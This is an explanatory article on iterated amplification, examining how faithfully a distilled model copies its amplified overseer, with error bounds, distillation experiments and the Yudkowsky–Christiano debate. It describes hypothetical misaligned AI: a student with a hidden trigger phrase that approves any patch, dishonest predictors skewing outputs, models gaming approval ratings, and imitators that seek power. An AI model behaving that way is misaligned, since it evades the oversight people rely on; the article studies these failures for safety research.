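# What it means for a distilled model to faithfully reproduce an amplified overseer

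## Iterated amplification and the step that copies the overseer

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that no person could do or check unaided. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano devised it and published the first experiments with two colleagues in 2018, while he was at OpenAI. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many calls to an AI model. In distillation, the model trains on these answers until it can give similar ones in a single pass. Because the newly trained model is faster than the person and model working together, the person can then use it as an assistant on harder questions.

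Distillation is a copying step, and the hope is that the copy will keep whatever care the person took over the answers. People have long disputed whether it does. "Copy" could mean that the model agrees with the slow team on the questions that usually come up, that it agrees on every question anyone could ask, or that it reaches its answers on the same grounds as the team. A model can do one of these without the others.

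### Why human feedback runs out

A machine-learning model learns from a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. A program can supply the signal for Go, because it can tell who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) address tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task or understand enough of it to judge a machine's performance. Developers could in principle wait for results, but the designer of a transit system would wait ten years for each data point. In practice, they often train on a substitute measure that is quick to collect, and a model under strong pressure to improve that measure may improve nothing else. For example, a model rewarded for reported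 user satisfaction can learn to keep up false appearances.

Christiano and his colleagues start from the observation that someone who cannot do a whole task can often still split it into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, uses network security as its example. Defending a set of servers and routers can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Repeated splitting eventually produces tasks as small as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The method requires people to be able to both split tasks and make these small judgements. Christiano and his colleagues concede that their experiments, which used a hand-written program in place of a person, give no evidence that people can split messy real tasks.

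### How the cycle runs

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human, H, answers a question with access to the current model, M. Christiano and colleagues call the model X and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the same procedure. The combined system of human and model is usually called the amplified overseer, and the model that learns from it is the student.

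Suppose H is a software engineer who must decide whether a patch, a proposed change to a program, is safe to accept. She can ask M fifty questions, such as which functions the patch touches, whether text from an outside user can reach a particular database query unchecked, and whether the new version of a library comes from its usual publisher. M answers each question separately, and H weighs the answers and approves or rejects the patch. In symbols, H receives a question Q, asks subquestions Q₁ through Qₖ one at a time (here k = 50), gets back Aᵢ = M(Qᵢ) for each, and settles on a final answer A.

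Distillation then trains M to predict A from Q, using pairs (Q, A) that leave out the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition, and that M may end up solving the problem in a totally different way, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat it as a whole. They count this as a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. As a result, the basic procedure pushes M towards the engineer's reasons only to the extent that they happen to be the easiest route to her answers.

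To save human time, the 2018 implementation trains a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and what she would conclude. H′ then takes her place in producing the training pairs, so the student copies a team in which a model imitating H has already replaced her. Developers can compare an ordinary supervised model with the true labels, but in the intended uses of amplification the only labels available are the overseer's own answers. The goal is only implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results.

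The cycle repeats because one round improves M only slightly. At first M answers at random and H has to work alone, so M learns the few things she can answer without help. With M's help on those, she can answer slightly harder questions, which M then learns too. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a widely read summary of the scheme, writes the loop as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where A is the model. It compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a slow search uses a neural network to find better moves than the network would pick by itself, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices. Iterated amplification has only H to keep the training on track, because it has no equivalent of the win or loss that ends a game of Go.

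The gain from each round of amplification can be small. Christiano and colleagues remark that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, a model can still learn from the team. Distillation keeps the number of workers from growing with each round. Without it, an engineer with fifty human assistants is a staff of 51. If each assistant had fifty more, the staff would be 2,551 (1 + 50 + 2,500), and one further layer would bring it to 127,551, all for a single patch. Distillation trains one fast model to replace each layer, so every round needs only one engineer and fifty calls to the model.

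Distillation loses some of the amplified system's ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes a system that starts at ability X, gains a from amplification, and loses d in distillation, so a round is worth running only if a is greater than d. On this account, the distilled model is expected to be an imperfect copy, and the question is which imperfections matter.

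### HCH, the limit of perfect copying

Now suppose that d were zero and the student matched its teacher exactly. Call the random starting model M₀ and let each new model satisfy Mₙ₊₁(Q) = Amp(Mₙ)(Q) for every question Q. If the engineer ignores the noise from M₀, then M₁ answers as she would alone. M₂ answers as she would after consulting fifty copies of herself, M₃ as she would if each of those copies had fifty more to consult, and so on down. The process settles when another round changes nothing, that is, when M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) for all Q. Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point of Amp. Christiano's name for this one is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", and Hubinger describes it as a massive tree of humans who consult each other. (The equation alone does not quite pin HCH down. If H passed every question on unchanged, any model at all would satisfy it, so the tree needs people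 who at some depth answer for themselves.)

That argument depends on the words "for every question." M also has to answer the engineer's subquestions and those of her imagined assistants, and one wrong answer low in the tree can change the verdict at the top. Agreement on most questions is therefore not enough to produce HCH. Hubinger notes in a footnote that the limit requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which means infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. No training run will meet those conditions, so HCH serves as a reference point for argument.

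"The overseer" can therefore mean two things. It can mean the current Amp(M), the engineer together with this month's model, which the student copies in each round and which changes between rounds. The engineer may approve a patch in March and reject it in June, when she has a better model to question, and a student that matched her perfectly in March would then be wrong by the June standard. "The overseer" can also mean HCH, which is fixed but which nobody can consult. A student could even come closer to HCH by departing from the current overseer. Tests of fidelity can only use the current Amp(M), or a substitute that is easier to run, whereas Hubinger's case for trusting the goal of imitation depends on the properties of HCH.

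### Matching the overseer's answer, or earning its approval

In imitative amplification, the method described so far, training compares the student's answer to a question with Amp(M)'s and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. In approval-based amplification, Amp(M) rates the student's answer, and training adjusts the student to earn higher ratings. The engineer with her fifty calls would rate the student's review of a patch and might never write one herself. A reader commenting on Cotra's post described the overseer as "passive" in imitation, where it serves as a template, and "active" where it gives ratings, and added that a passive overseer hardly oversees anything.

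The choice between imitation and approval changes what counts as an error. Spotting a flaw the overseer missed is a mistake under imitation, but it earns the student a high mark under approval if the overseer can recognise a good point on seeing it. An answer that only looks like a good point earns the same mark. Hubinger shows that the limit changes too, from a tree of humans (HCH) to one in which humans alternate with models, each built to maximise the approval of a human who consults another such model. He thinks it would be quite difficult to produce a guarantee about that tree's aims, because the models may game the ratings. However, the limit can still be HCH if the approval score measures how far the student's answer is from what the human would have said before seeing it.

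In comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano called maximising the overseer's approval "my preferred approach to distillation". Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a mixture: imitation to start training the new model, then rewards that the amplified system helps to set, then training against scenarios designed to tempt the model into subversion. Zhu lists the idea that the agenda relies on imitation alone as a common misconception. Imitation and approval differ little when the model only gives a verdict on a patch, since an engineer who would reject the patch will seldom give top marks to "approve". They differ more once the model can argue for its verdict, because the argument can change her mind.

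Developers today mostly use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight", and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define its aim as feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as the feedback of a human who understood all the system's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect. They list iterated amplification among the methods but plan to work mainly on debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still includes iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms and describes the evidence on amplified oversight as mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory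 running such protocols in production. Current research does include methods closely related to the copying step. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the teacher is a strong model that has read a weaker model's critique of its answer, and the student is the same strong model without the critique, trained to behave as if it had read one.

### Three standards and three students

Shah and colleagues expect limited, expensive oversight to keep a system from causing harm in the average case, but warn that rare failures may remain. A copy of the overseer can therefore be judged by how well it matches the overseer on average or by whether it also matches in rare cases. It can also be judged by whether it reproduces the reasons behind the overseer's answers.

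- **On-distribution agreement:** the student's answers match the overseer's on average over the kind of questions that training used.
- **Worst-case agreement:** the student's answers match the overseer's on every input or, in a milder version, never differ from them in a catastrophic way.
- **Agreement in reasons:** the student's answers depend on the same considerations as the overseer's, or serve the same aim.

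Three students have each trained on the engineer's verdicts. She then judges 10,000 new patches, using her fifty calls on each, and the students judge the same patches. Student A runs a weaker form of her checks and gets ten hard patches wrong. Student B relies on the past record of each patch's author, which predicts the engineer's verdicts well, and also gets ten wrong. Student C agrees with her on all 10,000, but it would approve any patch containing a certain phrase, which appears in about one patch in a million.

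| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 10,000 patches | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Place by on-distribution agreement | joint second | joint second | first |
| Place by worst-case agreement | first | second | third |
| Place by agreement in reasons | first | third | second, or unknown |

C would get a perfect score on about 99% of tests like this one, because 10,000 random patches have only about a 1% chance of including the phrase even once. C would also still rank first on a longer test. It departs from the engineer on at most one patch in a million, while A and B do so on roughly one in a thousand, so by average agreement C is the best copy by a wide margin.

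All three fail strict worst-case agreement, because each differs from the engineer on some input. The milder version depends on what a hostile author could get past them. Anyone who learns the phrase could get anything past C. B would also let anything through, but only from someone who had built up a good record or stolen a trusted account. To get past A, the author has to write a patch whose flaw lies deeper than A's checks reach. Such a patch might still be ruinous, so A ranks first but is still not safe.

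Judged by its reasons, A does the engineer's job less well than she does, while B does a different job, even on the 9,990 patches where its verdict matches hers. C is harder to place. If it runs her checks on ordinary patches, it shares her reasons almost everywhere and belongs between A and B. But it could equally be relying on something else that happens to track her verdicts, and we cannot tell which from 10,000 agreements. Resubmitting the same patch under a different author's name would help with A and B, since A's verdict should stay the same and B's may change.

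## Agreement on the questions the model is trained on

On-distribution agreement comes down to one number, the disagreement rate. Take a question at random from some collection D, put it to the new student and to the overseer that trained it, and see whether their answers differ. The rate is the chance that they do:

ε(D) = Pr[Mₙ₊₁(Q) ≠ Amp(Mₙ)(Q)], for Q drawn at random from D.

Students A and B gave ten wrong verdicts in 10,000, a measured rate of 0.1%. Verdicts on patches are easy to compare, but comparing longer answers requires some measure of the distance between outputs. Even for verdicts, a low rate can mean little. If the engineer approves 95% of patches, a program that approves everything disagrees with her only 5% of the time.

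### Which questions count

The rate depends on D as much as on the student. The set of questions used in training is the obvious choice for D, but it can omit questions the student will be asked later. Once training ends, the engineer will use the student as her assistant and ask it whether outside text can reach a particular database query, or what a certain function does. A student that has only judged whole patches has no track record on these subquestions. Christiano and colleagues therefore require D to cover every subquestion that comes up inside Amp(M), as well as the questions people care about for their own sake. They leave the construction of such a D to the system's designer, and add that D also determines how the model divides its limited capacity between kinds of question.

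The student's own behaviour also changes the questions it faces. If it repairs a program through a series of edits, each edit determines the code it sees next. After a bad edit, it may see code that the overseer would never have written and that no training example resembled.

A low disagreement rate on one collection of questions may be a poor guide to the rate on another. Suppose patches to encryption code make up one in 10,000 of the training questions, and the student is then used by a security team for whom they make up one in ten. If the student disagrees with the overseer on all of them, they add 0.01 percentage points to its disagreement rate in training and 10 percentage points in use. In general, the rate can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio between a question's frequency in use and its frequency in training. The training rate places no limit on disagreement over questions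 that never occur in training.

### Errors over a sequence of steps

The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a student model learns to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors compound when the student's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the student errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. The chance that the student leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε, and it may then get every step wrong for up to T steps. Its extra loss is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

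For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is ten lost steps, whereas multiplying the two numbers gives only 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which a wrong output misleads the next prediction. For the same number of steps and error rate, their formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

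Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The student first trains on the expert's own runs. Then the student acts, the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the student retrains on all the data. As this cycle repeats, the training set comes to include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. If the student's error rate in its own situations is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the next edit can undo a bad one, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When a bad edit deletes the only copy of a database, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The ε in this bound may also be larger than the ε in the earlier one, because the student's own situations can be harder to learn than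 the expert's.

For over a decade, people took the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can do much better with a different training objective, one already standard for language models. Training adjusts the student to give high probability to every action in the expert's complete runs (the "log loss"), where the older analysis counted wrong actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student then falls short of the expert by no more than

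8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn, and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. If a run earns one point for final success, then R = 1 and the length of the task drops out altogether. If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the loss grows linearly.

The proof counts the runs in which the student and the expert disagree at least once. The two act identically until their first disagreement, so the share of such runs is the same whether the expert or the student is in control. That removes the penalty for moving from the expert's situations to the student's. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues show that, with n complete demonstrations, the error rate can be lower than the older analysis assumed. They also prove that having the expert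 label the student's own situations brings no general improvement under their assumptions. In their experiments on simulated walking and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the student worse. The results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

The guarantee assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the student uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Language models do use the same parameters at every step, but a fast model probably can't reproduce a slow team exactly, and a human overseer may answer the same question differently on another day. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert varies and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi,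 Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no available student matches the expert, training by next-token prediction falls further behind the best available student as sequences get longer. Amplification may therefore not be among the cases where plain copying is known to avoid compounding errors.

### Errors across many calls

Amplification can multiply errors in another way, because each of the overseer's answers depends on many calls to the model. If a verdict depends on 1,000 calls and the model has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each, at least one call will be wrong about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even the engineer's fifty calls would include an error about 5% of the time.

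But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since every call goes to the same model. If M misunderstands a library, it may get every question about that library wrong. Correlation doesn't change the average of one error per 1,000 calls, but it does change how the errors are distributed across verdicts. The share of verdicts involving an error could be anywhere from 0.1%, if M fails on either all 1,000 calls for a verdict or none of them, to 100%, if the errors are spread evenly with exactly one per verdict.

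Clustered errors leave most verdicts unaffected but make the affected ones harder to correct. Suppose each copy of the model answers one question in a thousand wrongly, and an engineer asks three copies the same question and takes the majority answer. She will be wrong about three times in a million if the copies' errors are independent, but still once in a thousand if the copies always err together.

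How much damage a wrong subanswer does depends on the engineer. Let k be the number of calls she makes and s the chance that one wrong subanswer changes her verdict. Let e be the model's total error rate, measured against the model that perfect copying would have produced by the same round. Wrong subanswers then spoil at most about a fraction ske of her verdicts, and distillation adds its own disagreement rate ε:

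e (next round) ≤ sk · e (this round) + ε.

With fifty calls and s = 1%, sk is one half, and the total error never exceeds 2ε however many rounds there are. With s = 10%, sk is five, so the bound grows about fivefold each round and soon guarantees nothing. An engineer who cross-checks what she hears can keep s low, much as an expert who can recover from bad actions keeps u low. (All this assumes that ε holds for the subquestions, and not only for whole patches.)

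### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this build-up in their 2018 experiments. They trained models on five toy tasks, with problem sizes that rose from 8 to 64:

- find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same reshuffle;
- work out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables;
- add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern;
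- find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links;
- find the root of the tree that contains a given point.

H′ learned to split these questions using 6,000 to 24,000 calls, depending on the task, to the hand-written algorithm that played the human. Ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

The reshuffling task shows why the choice of D mattered. To find where an item goes after 63 reshuffles, the algorithm finds where it goes after 31, then where it goes from there after another 31, and then looks up one more reshuffle. The answer for 31 depends in the same way on the answer for 15, then 7, then 3. If every number of reshuffles from 2 to 63 had been equally likely, questions about two or three reshuffles would have made up only about 3% of the training questions, although the answers to all the others depend on them. Christiano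 and colleagues instead chose the number's length in binary first, which raised that share to 20%.

In the reshuffling task, whose training the paper plots in detail, the student was always less accurate than the amplified system. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the student was one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right. If two subanswers are each right 99% of the time, both will be right only about 98% of the time. In the distance task, the algorithm had some protection against wrong subanswers. It could use an error-free lookup to check whether a proposed first step was a real link, and it could return a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent.

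The student moved up to larger problems whenever it matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, with question marks left out. This is a fairly loose test of on-distribution agreement. For the main comparison, the team measured accuracy against the correct answers on new problems of mixed sizes. Amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with supervised learning. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. The agreement and accuracy figures are both averages. The team did not search for inputs on which a student would fail badly, or examine how the students reached their answers.

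### Students that could match their teachers but do not

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested on image classifiers whether the remaining disagreement arises because the student is too small or has seen too few examples. Its main measure, average top-1 agreement, is the share of images to which student and teacher give the same label.

Given enough images, a student trained to copy a small network that read handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of new images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement on new photographs stayed below 80% even with the largest training set in that experiment. The student had exactly the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Stanton and colleagues also tried a team of five networks as the teacher and many ways of altering the training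 images, and the best combination reached 86% agreement.

Stanton and colleagues then measured agreement on the images used to train the student. A smaller student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 79% of these images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. More data could not fix this, because the student was failing to match the labels it already had. Finally, they started the student's parameters partway between random values and the teacher's. A quarter of the way to the teacher's values, training still produced a poor copy, but at three eighths the student reached nearly 100% agreement. They concluded that a faithful copy existed but that ordinary training could not find it from a random start.

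They also found that a student's accuracy is a poor measure of its fidelity. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the copying failed. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because good classifiers tend to agree wherever they are right. The engineer could run the same control by training a student on a colleague's verdicts. If that student matches her verdicts as often as her own student does, hers may have learned little that is specific to her.

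Those were small networks by today's standards, but accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity in language models too. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought students' responses closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that the correlation between closeness and performance was weak and statistically insignificant. It measured closeness by overlap in wording and similarity of meaning. Both measures compare only the text the models produce, and two models can produce similar text in different ways.

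### Training on the student's own output

Many developers now train language models with on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains and replicates the method. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) at that point. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The two models are therefore compared on text that the student produces.

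The gains in efficiency can be large. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported that distillation reached 74.4% on a set of competition math problems after 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours. Thinking Machines raised a student from 60% to 70% on the same problems with about 77,000 prompts, and estimated that plain copying would have taken about two million.

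Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also tracked the student's agreement with its teacher, which is closer to what an amplified overseer needs than higher scores are. At each point in the student's text, they compared the student's 16 most likely tokens with the teacher's. In successful training, the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, and the shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the probability. A better overseer is not always easier to copy, however. In a failed run, the overlap barely moved, even though the teacher was larger and slightly more capable than one that had taught the same student successfully.

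The method also relies on the teacher acting well in the situations the student gets into. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) states that DAgger has an advantage only if the expert's action in those situations is worth imitating. This condition may often fail. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a teacher can become unreliable after a student error. Li and colleagues measured the effect by having a teacher take over long answers that the student had begun. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, they were only two points more accurate.

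An example from Thinking Machines shows how a student can agree with its teacher and still be wrong. A puzzle asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead the student astray but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it. The student's last step therefore agrees with the teacher token by token, although the teacher solves the puzzle correctly by itself. An engineer testing a distilled model would need to compare its complete answers with those the overseer gives when it starts from the question.

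Training the student to copy the teacher on the student's own text also passes on whatever the teacher does there, good or bad. When plain copying uses problems with known answers, developers can first discard the teacher's wrong solutions, as *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* did. Amplification is meant for questions without known answers, so neither form of copying could filter out the overseer's mistakes this way.

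### What a random test can certify

Suppose a student agrees with the engineer on all 10,000 randomly chosen test patches. Its true disagreement rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 10,000 tests the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. For students A and B, with ten disagreements each, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%.

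A bound of 0.03% is good for a single verdict but weak for a long computation. If a verdict depends on 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 30%. Keeping that chance below 5%, without assuming that errors are independent, requires an error rate below 0.005% per call, and showing this would take about 60,000 tests with no disagreements. The tests would also have to use the subquestions the engineer actually asks, in the same proportions.

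Student C would still pass about 99% of such tests, because its phrase occurs in only one patch in a million. The engineer would need to check about three million patches to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase even once. At ten minutes per patch, including her fifty calls, this would take her 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. A deliberate search for rare failures might find the phrase sooner.

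None of this matters much in a low-stakes setting, where one bad patch in a million does little harm and retraining can correct the fault. But it matters a great deal if an attacker learns the phrase, because patches that contain it will then no longer be so rare. The test would also need to be repeated after every round of amplification, since both the student and the overseer it should match would have changed.

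## What counts as close when the copy is imperfect

A disagreement rate counts every wrong answer equally, whether the student has rejected a harmless patch or let an attacker in. A developer who accepts an imperfect copy therefore has to decide which errors to accept. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote objections to iterated amplification, many of them about this problem, and Christiano added replies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the exchange.

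Yudkowsky conceded that an exact imitation of a human would be just as safe as that human, and he named people, including Christiano, whom he would trust with enormous power. But real copies are inexact, and he did not know how fast the safety guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse.

### The Rubik's Cube program

Exactness matters to Yudkowsky because of what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Checking that a program does X is much easier than checking that it wasn't also designed to do something else. Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program, check that it solves the cube, count the moves, and reward the AI accordingly. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals, and these tests would not reveal it.

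Exact imitation removes the need to search the copy's output for hidden extras. If the human would have written a plain cube solver, the copy writes one too.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to catch hidden extras through informed oversight, in which the overseer has insight into the model's thinking, and to handle rare failures with separate techniques for worst-case performance. If both worked, imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" but would not pursue goals of their own. He wrote that if someone convinced him either part was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

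Both men thought that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky's example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. A program that beats Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine able to imitate people exactly would have to be more capable than the people it imitates, so developers would need a reason to trust it before having it imitate anyone.

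### Kinds of inexactness

How much safety survives depends on the way in which the copy is inexact. Yudkowsky considers three possibilities.

He expects numerical closeness between the copy's output and the original's to protect very little against a clever adversary, because small changes can have large effects. For example, a patch that differs from the engineer's by one character can load a malicious library whose name is one letter away from the real one.

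The copy might instead behave exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky would consider the guarantee pretty good if developers knew that this was the only difference. A slightly less able Christiano makes more mistakes, but he does not hide phone signals in a cube solver. Student A is this kind of copy because it runs a weaker form of the engineer's checks. It is hard, though, to know that a copy has no other differences.

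Finally, a copy might count as close if a human judge cannot tell it from the original. Developers can train for this directly. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a setup where one model writes answers, a second tries to tell them from a human's, and the first is rewarded for fooling the second. Yudkowsky thinks passing a human judge's inspection gives no protection against side effects a human cannot detect, such as the phone signals.

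In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic about indistinguishability. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor and easily recognised imitation, so training it to be indistinguishable from a human pushes it away from that outcome. The argument covers only acts that give the imitator away, so it doesn't rule out smaller harms that look like ordinary human work, such as a patch with a well-hidden flaw.

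Krueger raised another possibility in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Because people plan, a good imitator of people probably learns to plan, but it may get some detail of the planning wrong. For example, imitating a human who plans for the next few weeks could produce a copy that plans without any time limit, and such a planner may seek power. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, since the error might be harmless. Cohen and Hutter include his argument among the six they try to rebut. The copy could still agree with the human on almost every decision, because a planner with no time limit and one with a long limit mostly choose the same next step.

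### Adding to a risk or multiplying it

Some of these differences can be put in numbers. For a given question, let P(B) be the probability that the overseer's answer belongs to some set B, such as the answers that leak a password, and let Q(B) be the same probability for the student. A bound on the total variation distance limits the gap by addition:

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + ε, for every B.

A ratio bound limits it by multiplication:

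Q(B) ≤ r · P(B), for every B.

Suppose the overseer has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking a password in any given answer. With ε = 0.001, the student's chance could be just over one in a thousand, about a million times as high. With r = 10, it could be at most one in 100 million. Over a million answers, the first student could leak the password about 1,000 times, while the second would have at most a 1% chance of leaking it at all.

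The disagreement rate gives only the additive kind of guarantee. If the student and the overseer give different answers on 0.1% of questions, the frequency of any kind of answer can differ between them by at most 0.1 percentage points. Those disagreements could all be harmless or all be leaks. Random testing does not easily establish a ratio bound either. To show with 95% confidence that leaks are rarer than one in 100 million, the engineer would need about 300 million tests without a leak.

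Log loss is also weak here. The amount by which the student's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the overseer to the student:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all answers x.

Each term is weighted by P(x), so an answer that the overseer never gives contributes nothing, however likely the student is to give it. Such answers raise the loss only by taking probability away from the answers the overseer does give. If the student takes the same fraction η from each of the overseer's answers and puts it on forbidden ones, the loss rises by −log(1 − η), which is almost exactly η when η is small. A one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a password therefore adds 0.001 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the overseer uses two harmless phrasings equally often and the student uses them 25% and 75% of the time,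 that adds 0.14 nats, over 140 times as much.

By contrast, a student that gives zero probability to something the overseer does incurs an infinite loss, so training rewards it for keeping a little probability on almost everything.

On-policy distillation reverses the comparison and uses KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if the student ever does something that has zero probability under the overseer. In practice, if the student leaks a password once in a million answers, developers have to sample a million answers on average before the penalty applies once.

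### How many samples expose a bad imitator

Yudkowsky used the weakness of log loss to estimate how much human labour it would take to detect and remove a dishonest imitator. In the scheme he considered, which was his understanding of an earlier proposal by Christiano, developers train a million varied predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one is honest. When the predictions differ, developers ask a real human and discard the predictors that did badly.

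In the version that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines a huge organisation of people who send one another a quadrillion messages. An attacker could corrupt its final output by replacing each of a billion messages with a probability of one in a million. A dishonest predictor can do this by moving one millionth of its probability from the true messages to the false ones. Each check, in which a human writes the real message, multiplies the odds on the dishonest predictor relative to an honest one by 0.999999. After a million checks, the odds have fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor takes seven million checks. With a million predictors, some of which can gain ground through lucky bets, Yudkowsky put the number at 14 million, and he suspected that each bad predictor might need that many. If each check takes a person one day, 14 million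 checks take about 38,000 years of labour.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He gave no method, calling it a tricky maths problem of the sort researchers are good at. He also said he had become pessimistic, for other reasons, about using large collections of predictors at all, and more hopeful about verification and making models transparent. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would be almost fatal.

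### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Later work limited a bad predictor's influence without first exposing it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that keeps learning while it acts, in a world that never restarts. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of the models that predicted the action well. It considers every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

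To choose an action, the imitator gives each option the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it. Suppose three models of the engineer put the chance that she approves a patch at 90%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that she rejects it at 10%, 20% and 40%. The imitator approves with probability 60%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks her in the remaining 30% of cases. If any top model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking her. A dishonest model can therefore make the imitator ask more often, but cannot make it take an action that the true model rules out.

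As long as the true model stays in the top set, the imitator by itself is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action, which is a ratio bound with r = 1. If we also count the cases where the demonstrator is asked and takes the action herself, the total ratio for one step is at most 1 + θ, where θ is the probability of asking, so the one-in-a-billion leak stays below two in a billion on a single step.

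Cohen and colleagues prove several things about the long run:

- The true model stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less.
- While the true model stays in the top set, any event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

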